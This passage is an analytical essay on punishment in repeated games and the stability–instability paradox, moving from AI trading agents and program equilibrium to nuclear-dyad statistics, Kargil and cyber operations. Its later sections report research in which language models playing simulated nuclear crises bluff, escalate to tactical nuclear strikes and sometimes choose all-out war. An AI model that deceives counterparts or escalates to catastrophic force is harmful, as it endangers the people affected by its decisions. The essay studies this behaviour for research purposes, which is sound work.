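Abreu's players move simultaneously, but agents on a trading platform usually take turns, with one sending a bill and the other then paying or disputing it. *When and How the Punishment Must Fit the Crime* (Mailath, Nocke and White, 2015) shows that taking turns can matter when players are impatient. In the paper's example, one player can leave the other alone, make a large grab worth 6, or make a small one worth 3. The victim can immediately fight back against the large grab, which cuts its value to 1 but costs the victim 1. In a second period, both players receive the same payoff of 6, 4 or 2.

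Cutting the prize from 6 to 2 is not enough to deter a grab worth 6, so the victim has to fight back. It will do so only if the prize is 4 for fighting and 2 for giving in. But if a prize of 4 also followed the small grab, the first player would make that grab and end up with 7, against 6 for behaving well, so the punishments for the two offences have to differ. This is an exception to Abreu's result, but it lends little support to the paradox. In another example in the same paper, about two firms investing together, the threat of ending all cooperation may well deter a slightly stingy offer, while a very stingy one requires something more.

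Observation is a more serious difficulty. For L to work, the bystanders must know both that A stole from B and that B let it go. When the victim is the only witness, it has to report the theft, and it may prefer not to. *Ostracism and Forgiveness* (Ali and Miller, 2016) analyses communities whose members pass on news of a cheat so that everyone can shun it. A victim may do better by cheating in its turn than by telling the truth. If the community expels cheats permanently, this temptation is so strong that no relationship can support more cooperation than the two partners could manage alone. Onlookers do help if the community combines exclusion with forgiveness.

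Bystanders may also know that someone has cheated without knowing whom to blame. *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) studies a population whose members take advice from a few competing language models. It proves a folk theorem: the models can approximately sustain any achievable outcome that gives each at least what it could guarantee itself. The main difficulty is identifying the model that deviated. In the paper's example, people are planners, burglars or drivers, and each of three models advises 80% of the people in one role and 10% in each of the others. If some burglars change their behaviour, the models can detect that one of them has changed its advice, but not which one.

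Even with perfect observation, the agents must all expect the same equilibrium. B removes A for a theft of 0.01 in one equilibrium and tolerates thefts of 0.99 forever in another, and folk theorems do not determine which will occur. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) predicts that language-model agents that look only at the present round will generally fail to reach a particular cooperative equilibrium. Agents that reason about continued play should succeed once choosing among equilibria has been made easier. This is encouraging for a platform whose operator publishes the expected response to each offence, but less so for agents that meet without common instructions.

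Some evidence suggests that agents can arrive at such expectations unaided. Sivachandran and Paleja build on earlier findings that simple pricing algorithms, each learning to maximise its own profit, come to punish rivals that cut prices. They model this behaviour as one of Abreu's schemes, an assumption they describe as empirically supported but have not formally established. The algorithms also learn over many rounds with the same rival, whereas two newly deployed trading agents would have no such history.

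Renegotiation could also weaken the threat of removal. Once A has stolen and B is about to remove A, both would be better off if A promised to stop and B kept its 9. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, doubt that players will carry out punishments that hurt both of them when they could agree to overlook the offence. If A expects such an agreement, it has little to fear. Farrell and Maskin find that, for two patient players, a punishment can survive renegotiation only if the punisher does at least as well while inflicting it as in ordinary times. A removal that leaves B any worse off fails this test.

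Their result concerns two players, and it may change when many others are watching. Ali, Miller and Yang (2017), in *Renegotiation-Proof Multilateral Enforcement*, find that when everyone can observe everyone else's conduct, the chance to renegotiate does not weaken punishment by many partners. When conduct is private, the same holds if one principal deals with many agents who can communicate with each other. An operator and its fifty agents could come close to that arrangement, but a collection of private trading relationships would not.

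An operator that punishes agents also needs a reason to carry out the punishment. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *Sustaining Cooperation* (2020), specialised enforcers lose something each time they punish, but they do it because everyone else would stop cooperating if they didn't. The loss of that future cooperation corresponds to L. When enforcement is effective enough, the best arrangement is for the enforcer to punish the offender once, as hard as it can, and for everyone then to resume cooperating. Adding a boycott would make things worse because it would reduce the future cooperation that motivates the enforcer to punish.

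### Agents that bind themselves

An AI agent might avoid most of these problems by giving up the choice of whether to remove a partner. If B publishes a program that automatically removes any partner whose bills look too high, K no longer affects what happens after a theft. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models exchange source code before the game so that each program can read the other. Two programs are in program equilibrium when neither side could do better by submitting a different one.

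Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium in 2004 and showed that it allows full cooperation even in a game played only once. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that the early constructions were brittle because they required the two programs' code to match exactly. Later programs cooperate whenever they can prove that the other program will too.

A commitment of this kind is credible only to the extent that the other side can check it. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists several weak points, including code that a partner cannot fully inspect and code that its owner can change after the inspection. The second is likely to be common. An agent trading for a company presumably has a manager who can overrule it, and a manager who stands to lose 9 over a theft of 0.1 will weigh whether to punish, which is the calculation the program was meant to prevent.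 A could also commit first by publishing a program that takes 0.5 a round whatever B does. B would then have to decide whether its own rule is still worth adopting.

If the commitment holds, the harm that removal would do to A now affects how much A takes. Let B's program remove any partner whose apparent loss exceeds 3 in a round, with the same error as before, and let D be the harm removal would do to A. A can weigh the gain from taking a little more against the added risk of removal, as Green and Porter's firms weigh the gain from producing a little more against the added risk of a price war. Taking a very small amount s adds about 0.0044 × s to A's risk of removal in that round, so it is worthwhile unless D is greater than about 226. A does best to take about 0.28 a round if D is 100, and about 0.55 if D is 50. Noise still allows petty theft when punishment is severe and certain to follow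 the signal, but more severe punishment now reduces the theft.

The drawback is that B's program would wrongly remove a given honest partner about once in 741 rounds, so with forty-nine honest partners B would lose one roughly every 15 rounds. If all fifty agents ran the same program, either side of any pair could cut off the other by mistake. Half of all the trading relationships on the platform would be gone within about 257 rounds, even if no agent ever stole anything.

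Acemoglu and Wolitzky also argue for specialised enforcers because of accidents. When a whole community punishes, one slip can start a breakdown, and they cite accounts of Somalia in which small transgressions led to major feuds. With specialised enforcers, a breakdown requires a producer to slip and then an enforcer to slip in response. If each slip independently had a 1 in 100 chance, the chance of a breakdown would be 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 100 under community punishment. Self-binding programs lack this second check unless someone builds it in.

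### Predictions that an experiment could test

If agents behave as the threshold formula implies, their thefts should cluster just below s*. With K at 9 and δ at 0.9, there should be many thefts of 0.8 or 0.9 and few above 1. Offenders who are unsure of K will leave a margin, which blurs the pattern, and those who find the limit by trial and error will steal gradually more until one is removed. A cluster could also come from a habit, such as always padding bills by the same percentage, so the better test is whether the cluster moves when the experimenter changes K.

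Under the threshold account, thefts should grow with K, the punisher's loss from removing an offender, and should not depend on the offender's loss. Raising K from 9 to 90 should increase thefts about tenfold, while raising only the offender's loss should change nothing. Agents following one of Abreu's schemes would instead steal very little in either condition, provided that the victim still lost enough by being lenient. Agents facing an automatic rule with noisy signals would steal less as their own loss from removal increased.

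An experimenter can also plant thefts of chosen sizes to check whether victims respond to small offences at all. A suitable measure, from Sivachandran and Paleja, is the total variation distance between how an agent acts after an offence and how it acts after honest conduct. It is 0 if the offence makes no difference and 1 if the two kinds of behaviour never overlap. An agent that cuts off 2% of partners after honest bills and 52% after padded ones scores 0.5. If victims follow the threshold, the score should be near 0 for small thefts and jump at s*. Sivachandran and Paleja show that if a tenth of the apparent offences and a tenth of the apparently honest acts are misclassified, the measured distance may be as much as 0.2 below the true one.

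Greater patience should make thefts smaller, but only if punishing brings the punisher a one-time loss. An experimenter can set patience by ending the game after each round with a probability of 10% or 1%, which corresponds to a δ of 0.9 or 0.99. Raising δ from 0.9 to 0.99 should shrink thefts from about 1 to about 0.09. In the model in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024), however, players' records depend partly on their own choices, and greater patience does not always bring more cooperation. An experiment on patience should therefore use records that the agents cannot edit.

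Reputation should have the largest effect. If every removal is private, each of forty-nine partners can take almost 1 from the same victim. If the experimenter announces each removal and the reason for it, and the other partners learn from it, the limit on what each can take could fall towards 0.02. A limit between these values would indicate how much they had learned.

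## The record of nuclear-armed states

An experimenter could raise the penalty for removing a trading partner and count the thefts that followed. Researchers cannot adjust the nuclear danger between two governments this way, so they study historical rivalries. Some count disputes over several decades to see whether nuclear-armed pairs of states behave differently from other pairs. Others study single conflicts to try to establish why one government attacked and the other held back.

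### Counting wars and lesser disputes

The unit of observation in most of the statistical studies is the pair-year, meaning one pair of countries in one calendar year, such as India and Pakistan in 1999. Rauchhaus (2009) used pair-year data to compare pairs in which both states, one state or neither had nuclear weapons. War and lesser disputes were both more likely when only one state had nuclear weapons. When both did, the odds of war dropped steeply, but the states took more risks in low-intensity disputes. Rauchhaus concluded that the evidence supported the stability–instability paradox.

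Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, used different methods on the same question and found support for neither half of the paradox. In their analysis, pairs of nuclear-armed states were not significantly less likely to fight wars, and not significantly more or less likely to engage in low-level conflict. Earlier work had implied that such pairs were about 2.7 million times less likely to go to war.

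A number that large usually means the estimation has gone wrong. Beiser-McGrath (2020), in *Separation and Rare Events*, tabulated Rauchhaus's data and found a war in none of the 805 pair-years in which both states had nuclear weapons, and in 62 of the other 454,814. When one group contains no wars, the standard way of fitting such data has no finite answer, because the fit keeps improving as the estimated probability of war in that group approaches zero. The software eventually stops and reports a huge effect. Statisticians call this problem separation.

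The absence of wars between nuclear-armed states is also weaker evidence for deterrence than it seems. If nuclear-armed pairs had fought at the same rate as other pairs of states, 805 pair-years would have produced 0.11 wars on average, with about a 90% chance of none. This comparison is crude, since nuclear powers have more disputes than most states. But even if their underlying rate of war were ten times higher, there would still have been about a one-in-three chance of no wars.

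Bell and Miller corrected for separation with a method devised by the statistician David Firth. In the simplest case, this means adding half an observation to every cell of the table. Beiser-McGrath shows that the correction can reverse the result when both wars and nuclear-armed pairs are rare. The table below shows its effect on Rauchhaus's raw counts. Instead of applying the correction, the last row adds the Kargil war of 1999. Rauchhaus's data do not count it as a war, although Kapur puts the battle deaths above the usual threshold of 1,000.

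| How the wars are counted | Wars per 100,000 pair-years, both states nuclear-armed | Wars per 100,000 pair-years, all other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Rauchhaus's counts | 0 | 13.6 |
| Half an observation added to each cell | 62 | 13.7 |
| Kargil added as one war | 124 | 13.6 |

The corrected rate of war for nuclear-armed pairs is about 4.5 times the rate for other pairs (Beiser-McGrath gets six times, using rounded figures). Counting Kargil as a war raises it to about nine times. The statistical finding about wars therefore depends on whether one adds a hypothetical half-war or counts Kargil, so Bell and Miller's finding of no significant difference in wars is not very secure either. These figures do not show that nuclear weapons cause wars. Rainey (2016), in *Dealing with Separation in Logistic Regression Models*, found that Firth's approach often yields smaller estimates and narrower margins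 of error than even a highly sceptical researcher's assumptions would.

Separation doesn't explain the disagreement about lesser disputes, because nuclear-armed states have had plenty of those. The disagreement may arise partly because Bell and Miller controlled for each pair's earlier conflicts. States that are already fighting over a border are more likely both to seek nuclear weapons and to go on fighting, so an analysis that ignores their history may wrongly attribute the later fighting to the weapons. But controlling for history can also hide an effect of the weapons. If nuclear weapons caused a series of border clashes in the 1990s, each clash would partly predict the next, and the analysis might attribute the later clashes to the earlier ones instead of to the weapons.

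Bell and Miller did find more low-level conflict when only one of the two states had nuclear weapons. They suggest that states expand their interests after acquiring the weapons. This mechanism differs from the paradox because it does not require mutual deterrence. Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, argues that their finding depends heavily on including every pair of states in the world.

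### Which pairs belong in the comparison

Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, criticize both earlier studies for including unsuitable pairs of countries. Most pairs have no reason to fight and no prospect of acquiring nuclear weapons, so they provide little evidence of what India and Pakistan would have done without the bomb. Many nuclear-armed pairs are unsuitable too. Britain and France, for example, are allies, but such an analysis gives them as much weight as the United States and the Soviet Union.

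The data cover 1954 to 2010 and score each pair of states in each year from 0 (no dispute) to 6 (the most severe conflict). The average is 0.25 for the 44 nuclear-armed pairs and 0.01 for pairs with no nuclear weapons. The higher average seems to support the paradox, but it mostly reflects five rivalries rather than nuclear-armed states in general. Those five pairs account for roughly 85% of the conflict measured between nuclear-armed states, and India and Pakistan, with an average of 3.54 over 21 years, account for about a quarter. Twenty-five of the 44 pairs had no conflict.

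To get a better comparison, Bailo and Goldsmith used synthetic control, which combines several pairs of states that never became jointly nuclear into an artificial pair. They weighted these pairs so that the artificial pair's conflict record resembled the real pair's before both states in the real pair had nuclear weapons. They then compared the two records after that point and treated any gap as the possible effect of the weapons. They could do this for only three rivalries.

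| Rivalry | Both armed from | Main components of the artificial pair | Real conflict afterwards, compared with the artificial pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 1990 | Egypt–Israel (57%), Greece–Turkey (32%) | Clearly higher |
| China–India | 1988 | Nicaragua–Costa Rica (53%), Greece–Turkey (35%) | About the same, near zero |
| North Korea–United States | 2006 | Israel–Saudi Arabia (35%), Greece–Turkey (29%) | Lower |

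Only India and Pakistan behaved as the paradox predicts. Bailo and Goldsmith also tested a narrower version based on Powell's 2015 model, in which nuclear weapons embolden a challenger that is weaker but cares more about the dispute. They judged that Pakistan and North Korea both fit that description, but only Pakistan behaved as the model predicts. They had expected no increase in conflict between China and India, since neither cared much about their border after the 1960s. Goldsmith has since called the evidence for the paradox "very flimsy".

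The negative results are not decisive. The North Korean comparison has only four years of data after 2006, and it is debatable whether North Korea could have delivered a warhead then. Bailo and Goldsmith note that it did not convincingly demonstrate a missile-deliverable warhead until 2013. The conflict measure also leaves out South Korean casualties, so the 2010 sinking of the corvette *Cheonan*, which killed 46 sailors, counts only as a modest dispute between North Korea and the United States. Small attacks on a rival's ally are among the things the paradox is supposed to explain.

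The positive result also has problems. Egypt and Israel, which signed a peace treaty in 1979, make up more than half of the artificial India–Pakistan. Its calm after 1990 may reflect that treaty more than what India and Pakistan would have done without nuclear weapons. The measure also gives its highest fatality score to any conflict with at least 1,000 deaths, so Kargil gets the same score for deaths as the much bloodier war of 1971. The insurgency in Indian-held Kashmir, which Pakistan supported, began in the late 1980s, before the comparison counts both states as nuclear-armed. Kapur traces its origins to decades of Indian misrule, including rigged elections and the arrest of elected officials.

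### More stable and less stable pairs

These studies all compare states that have nuclear weapons with states that do not, but Snyder and Jervis's claim was about how stable the nuclear balance is between states that already have them. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024) tests that claim more directly, using a dataset that records whether either side in a nuclear-armed pair had an incentive to strike first. Trager finds a strong relationship between stability and conflict in these data, and argues on theoretical grounds that an incentive to strike first makes conventional war much less likely.

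Trager's result is the most direct statistical support for the original argument, but it comes from the same small set of rivalries. Other changes in those rivalries may also accompany stability, because a state usually acquires a secure second strike after years of building up its forces, and those years may bring new ambitions, allies and places to quarrel over. A pair may also be stable by Trager's measure without being safe. Even if India and Pakistan each had an arsenal that would survive a surprise attack, a tank battle near a border city could escalate to nuclear war. Kapur uses "strategic stability" to mean a low probability of such escalation, so Trager's result and Kapur's account of South Asia can both be right.

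Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, argue that the mixed results of earlier studies come from overlooking indirect conflict, a distinct form of limited conflict. They added a measure of it and found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were significantly more likely to engage in it. This finding fits the Cold War record of proxy wars better than a count of direct clashes does. But nuclear powers also tend to be rich states with clients and interests in many regions, so they might have backed opposite sides in other people's wars even without nuclear weapons.

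### Kargil

Writers on the paradox return most often to India and Pakistan, and they argue most about the Kargil war. Both countries tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. In February 1999 their prime ministers signed the Lahore Declaration, which committed them to preventing conflict "in both the nuclear and conventional fields". Within months they were at war, after Pakistani soldiers and some civilian insurgents crossed the Line of Control that divides Kashmir and occupied a strip of Indian-held territory 8 to 12 kilometres deep along a 150-kilometre front. The war, the two countries' first in twenty-eight years, lasted about eight weeks. India fought to recover the territory but did not send its army across the Line of Control.

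The committee that reviewed the Kargil war for the Indian government judged that Pakistan had exploited the room for conflict short of full-scale war. Sumit Ganguly, a scholar of the conflict whom Kapur quotes, wrote that Kargil "conformed closely" to what the paradox predicts.

Kapur disagrees, citing the balance of conventional forces. In Cold War Europe, the Soviet Union might have wanted to change the borders and was also thought to have the stronger army, so it could expect to win if nuclear weapons cancelled each other out. In South Asia, Pakistan wanted to change the borders but was the weaker state. India had about 1.17 million active soldiers to Pakistan's 550,000, and roughly twice as many combat aircraft.

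Pakistan had rough parity near the border, and surprise might have given it an advantage for the first few weeks of a war. But Kapur estimates that India could have fielded about twenty-five divisions to Pakistan's twenty-one within three weeks, and twenty-eight to twenty-one after six. Over some months, India could then have captured critical territory and cut Pakistan's lines of communication. A Pakistani government that thought nuclear escalation very unlikely would have had strong reason to fear this, and so to stay out of Kargil.

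Kapur concludes that Pakistan was bold because nuclear war was a real possibility. A raid on some mountain posts was unlikely to cause one immediately, but a full-scale Indian invasion might. Pakistan could therefore launch a small attack and expect India to hold back the large-scale response that would have defeated it. The danger also drew in foreign governments, which might press India into a settlement better for Pakistan than it could win by itself. Kapur adds that the danger encourages such attacks only up to a point, since nobody would raid a border post if the raid itself were likely to start a nuclear war.

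In this account, the aggressor doubts that a small attack will lead to catastrophe, while the victim fears that a large reply will.

The military facts support Kapur's reasoning, but they do not show what Pakistani or Indian leaders were thinking. Bailo and Goldsmith describe how scholars draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Kapur later reported that V. P. Malik, who commanded the Indian army during the war, said India stayed behind the Line of Control mainly out of concern for international opinion. Ganguly rejected that explanation, arguing that the public was angry, an election was near and the government had few qualms about using force. He inferred that fear of Pakistan's nuclear weapons must have been the main reason. Neither claim can be verified from the public record. If Malik was right, nuclear danger was not Pakistan's main protection at Kargil, although its leaders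 may still have attacked because they believed it would protect them.

Michael Cohen, another political scientist, defends the older reading that the paradox explains South Asia. He argues that the region resembles Cold War Europe more than Kapur allows, and that the effect of nuclear weapons on leaders is partly psychological and may fade. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, may have adopted a more moderate foreign policy after a crisis in 2002 in which both armies stayed mobilized for ten months. If so, this suggests that governments learn about nuclear danger by coming close to it, and that new nuclear powers are most reckless in their early years. The Soviet–American record is compatible with this, since it includes many more crises in the first two decades than in the last two.

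### India's replies since Kargil

Kapur wrote in 2005 that India had refused to answer Pakistani attacks with cross-border strikes, but India has since carried out such strikes. India announced raids across the Line of Control in 2016 and bombed a target inside Pakistan in 2019, each time after militants had killed Indian soldiers or police. In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-held Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck sites in Pakistan and in Pakistani-held Kashmir. Over the next few days the two countries attacked each other with missiles and drones, and each hit the other's air bases. They agreed to a ceasefire on 10 May.

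The May 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan can be read as a textbook case of the paradox, since the two nuclear powers exchanged strikes that neither would have risked if it had expected a nuclear war. It can also be read as a case of nuclear danger restraining both sides, since they stopped after four days, under US pressure. Choosing between these readings requires knowing how likely each government thought escalation was, and neither has any reason to disclose that honestly.

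For many years India seemed to have no reply between fighting on its own side of the Line of Control and a full-scale invasion. It has since found several, and has used larger ones over time. Fear may therefore paralyse a victim only until it develops a sanction that would harm it less than the most severe one. The attacks have continued, though some may have had little to do with the Pakistani government's calculations.

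It is also hard to know how much of this violence nuclear weapons caused. Pakistan went to war over Kashmir in 1947 and 1965, before either country had a nuclear arsenal. The dispute has not changed much since, and Pakistan might have sponsored the same insurgents without nuclear weapons. It might equally have launched a bigger war, in which case nuclear weapons reduced the violence. The statistical studies cannot settle the matter because countries like Pakistan acquire nuclear weapons in response to dangerous neighbours, so the effect of the weapons is hard to separate from the effect of the rivalry. There is also only one India–Pakistan rivalry to observe.

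### War at sea and operations in cyberspace

The geography of a dispute may affect how far it can go before it threatens either side's survival. Hiim and Tunsjø (2025), in *The U.S.-China Stability-Instability Paradox*, find that a limited conventional war between the United States and China in maritime East Asia is more likely than a land war was in Cold War Europe, and that it might escalate to a limited nuclear war. A plausible reason is that ships and uninhabited islands lie far from the cities that each side would use nuclear weapons to protect. A clash between two coastguards need not kill anyone, whereas a Soviet army crossing Germany would have met American troops and millions of civilians on the first day. This reasoning applies much less to a war over Taiwan, which has more than 23 million people and where both governments would have a great deal at stake. Since the limited war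 that Hiim and Tunsjø describe has not happened, their comparison is a forecast drawn from the paradox and cannot serve as evidence for it.

Cyber operations between nuclear-armed states are common. They are also the closest parallel between states to the dealings of software agents, because one side's program acts inside the other's systems, often in small steps and in secret. In 2020 a security company discovered that intruders had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds software, which American government departments used to manage their networks. The United States attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service, and in 2021 it imposed sanctions and expelled ten diplomats. Nobody proposed a military attack on Russia over stolen emails, and Russia could safely have assumed that nobody would.

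This looks like the behaviour the paradox predicts, with frequent minor aggression below the level that would bring armed retaliation. But a state doesn't need a nuclear deterrent to avoid retaliation for such acts. In 2012 a computer virus wiped the data from tens of thousands of machines at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. American officials blamed Iran. Neither Iran nor Saudi Arabia had nuclear weapons, yet no war followed. A conventional war would have been far too large and expensive a response to the loss of some office computers, which is enough to explain the restraint.

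Secrecy gives the victims of cyber operations a reason for tolerance that is missing from the border disputes. India knew within weeks who was on the ridges at Kargil. The victim of a cyber operation may take months to discover it and longer to establish who was responsible, and may have to reveal its own surveillance methods to prove it. Some of the restraint that looks like fear of escalation may be doubt about the culprit. Telling the two apart would require comparing operations that the victim could trace immediately with operations of the same size that it could not. Governments keep most of that information secret, but the operator of a platform for AI agents could record it for every transaction.

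## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers can put language models in charge of invented countries and run a crisis between them repeatedly, which they can't do with a real conflict such as the Kargil war. An early study of this kind was *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues, 2024). All five models tested escalated in some form, in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to enter arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

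Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, describes a later tournament in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). It is more relevant to the paradox because its players could fight at many levels short of all-out war.

### Three models and a ladder of thirty moves

The players were GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 3 Flash from Google. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each game, the two players led fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One country had more nuclear warheads (1,944 to 347) and the other had a larger army (140 divisions to 16).

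On each turn both players moved at the same time. A player first assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and separately chose what it would actually do. The announcement did not have to match the action, so a player could bluff.

Players chose from a ladder of 30 options, which Payne adapted from the work of the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one was a return to the starting positions. Eleven ran from a diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war. The other ten ran from talk of using nuclear weapons to an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Each option had a numerical value that the players could not see. The values were 80 for a full-scale conventional assault, 125 for nuclear signalling, 450 for a first strike with tactical (battlefield) nuclear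 weapons, 850 for a threat to destroy cities and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

After each turn, the side that chose the higher option gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices. A lead of 5 points won the game. Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won.

Any move worth 125 or more also carried a 5–15% risk of an accident, in which the computer raised the move by one to three rungs. The player learned of the accident, but its rival did not. The rule resembles Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance, except that in this game even a full-scale conventional invasion could not escalate by accident.

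### What the players did

Both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of the games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95%, and at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76%. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, and only one of these was a deliberate choice, made by Gemini. In the other two, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning (950) and a campaign of tactical strikes (725), and accidents turned both into all-out war.

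| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% of games | 79% | 64% |
| Threatened a strategic attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14%, all by accident |
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

No player ever made or offered a concession, though losing players sometimes fought less hard for a while. The mildest of their roughly 650 choices was to return to the starting positions, which they picked 45 times.

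GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between games without a deadline and games with one. Without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances. Its average move was worth 78, close to the value of a full-scale conventional assault, compared with 187 for Claude. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every appearance, and its average rose to 200.

### Fighting beneath a ceiling

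The results resemble the stability–instability paradox in some ways. Claude often threatened the enemy's cities but never went further. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a shorter account of the tournament, describes a firebreak between tactical and strategic nuclear use that the models almost always respected. Below it, the players fought hard. At least 268 of their 650 or so choices were nuclear signals, threats or strikes. The use of tactical weapons is consistent with this interpretation, since Snyder's "lower level" of conflict included it.

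The exception, Gemini's choice of all-out war, came in a scenario where both players were told that the side striking first would probably survive and dominate, while the side that hesitated faced annihilation. That is the opposite of strategic stability, so the theory would predict that the ceiling fails there.

GPT-5.2's defeats are the clearest sign that opponents disbelieved severe threats. In the games without deadlines, it had 57% of the nuclear strength but lost to every other model it faced. Across the tournament, it made 241 conditional threats ("if you do this, we will do that"), while Claude made 34. GPT-5.2 rarely backed its threats with action, and its rivals noticed. Claude wrote of one such opponent that "their own repeated de-escalation undermines their deterrent threats". Payne concludes that GPT-5.2's rivals came to expect passivity from it, which invited attack.

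These rivals were taking large amounts of territory, though, so the tournament provides little evidence about petty exploitation. The nearest case is the game that GPT-5.2 played against itself. It lasted all 40 turns, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, and one side slowly lost ground, ending 0.48 points behind. At that pace it would have taken more than 400 turns to lose the game outright. The losing player explained that a military reply might start an escalation that its rival, with a larger army and a greater appetite for risk, would be more willing to endure. This resembles the victim's fear of escalation in Schram's model, but it is only one game.

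Deadlines removed this tolerance. On the last turn of a contest in which the leader would take everything, GPT-5.2 wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". A deadline can turn a series of small losses into a single large one, and so push a victim past its tolerance threshold. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from training that rewards answers human raters like, which sets a high threshold for escalation without ruling it out, but acknowledges that an outsider cannot prove this. The scenarios with deadlines also had different stories and often higher stakes, so the effect of time pressure alone is uncertain.

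If training can make a model this reluctant to escalate, it could do the same to the fifty trading agents. An agent trained to avoid drastic steps would behave as if it had a lot to lose by cutting off a partner, which would raise its tolerance threshold. Partners might learn this, overcharge it for months, and then be surprised when it stopped all trade near the end of a contract. This is an inference from a war game, and trade is a very different setting.

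### How safe the ceiling was

These players were probably not safely deterred from all-out war. In 16 of the 21 games, at least one player threatened a strategic attack. The first rung of such threats was 850, and from there an accidental escalation of two or three rungs meant all-out war. If accidents of one, two and three rungs were equally likely, and the total risk of an accident was 10%, each turn at that rung had about a 6.7% chance of ending in all-out war. One such turn in each of the 16 games would produce about one accidental war on average, compared with the two that occurred in the tournament.

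Whether or not the players understood those odds, they were fighting without a secure peace. Their behaviour looks more like Powell's brinkmanship, except that they rarely gave way. After the 268 nuclear-level moves, opponents chose a milder action on the next turn only 25% of the time. The figure was 18% after tactical strikes, or 14% (4 of 28) by another count in the paper, and 27% after conditional threats.

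The paradox predicts that severe threats will fail to deter small offences. In this tournament, such threats also failed to prevent nuclear strikes, which suggests that deterrence only weakly limited escalation.

The 25% figure may understate deterrence, however, because it measures how often a rival stepped down, which is harder to achieve than stopping it from going further. If a player was about to launch a nuclear strike but responded to a threat by continuing its conventional war instead, the threat would count as a failure. The figure should also be compared with how often players stepped down after an ordinary conventional attack. If that rate was 10%, nuclear threats worked fairly well, but if it was 40%, they made matters worse.

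Payne also argues that mutual credibility can speed up a conflict. Two copies of Claude, which rated each other as highly credible, crossed the nuclear threshold on turn 4 and finished their game on turn 7. But two copies of GPT-5.2 gave each other similar ratings and played for 40 turns without a nuclear strike. Each pairing played only one game, and the difference between the models explains the results at least as well as credibility does.

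It is also unclear whether fear of retaliation kept the players from all-out war. Most games ended when one side gained a 5-point lead, so a winning player had no need to go further. Under the published rules, a game counts as mutual destruction only if both sides choose all-out war on the same turn. A side that launched alone gained territory, as it would with any other higher move, so neither side was guaranteed a second strike. GPT-5.2 described even its heaviest strikes as limited to military targets, which may reflect a reluctance it acquired in training and would have shown against an unarmed enemy too.

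### Rules that reward escalation

The game rewarded escalation by awarding territory to the player that escalated further, and a player that made a concession would usually lose territory. The scenarios also encouraged escalation. One included a warning that appearing weak would set off "a cascade of defections" to the rival. These incentives make the complete absence of concessions less surprising.

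Another rule made tactical nuclear weapons particularly useful. Until either side had used one, the game counted a threat against cities as 350 instead of 850, so the threat gained nothing against a rival also at 350. After the first tactical strike, the same threat counted as 850, and its lead of 500 gained a good deal of territory. The players could not see these numbers, but they saw the territory change after every turn and could have learned from it.

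A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that the accidents could only make a move more violent. They occurred 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games, and the paper's totals for each model include them. Accidents caused two of the three all-out wars, and they may also have added to the count of tactical use, since a nuclear threat is one rung below a nuclear strike. Although tactical nuclear use was common across games, the post points out that even the most aggressive model used tactical weapons or anything worse in at most 11% of its moves.

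League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, varied the goals of AI players in a simulated border dispute between two nuclear powers. At first, the players set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu, and the two countries avoided war. They avoided war again after League and Dawson gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, this time without even a demonstration explosion. The players used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

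The second of these tests changed the nuclear balance, and no war followed. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They suggest that a game's objectives cause escalation more than the models' character does, but acknowledge that their runs cannot settle the question. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, favour an explanation based on training. They write that the texts models learn from are full of arguments about threats and resolve but contain much less about how to accept defeat or end a war.

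Panda and Reddie also object that such games provide data on language models, not people. Payne's tournament had no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with national-security experts in a crisis between the United States and China without nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive. The lack of human players is a serious gap for a historian of nuclear crises. It matters less for studying how AI agents treat one another, because the aim is to explain the models' own behaviour.

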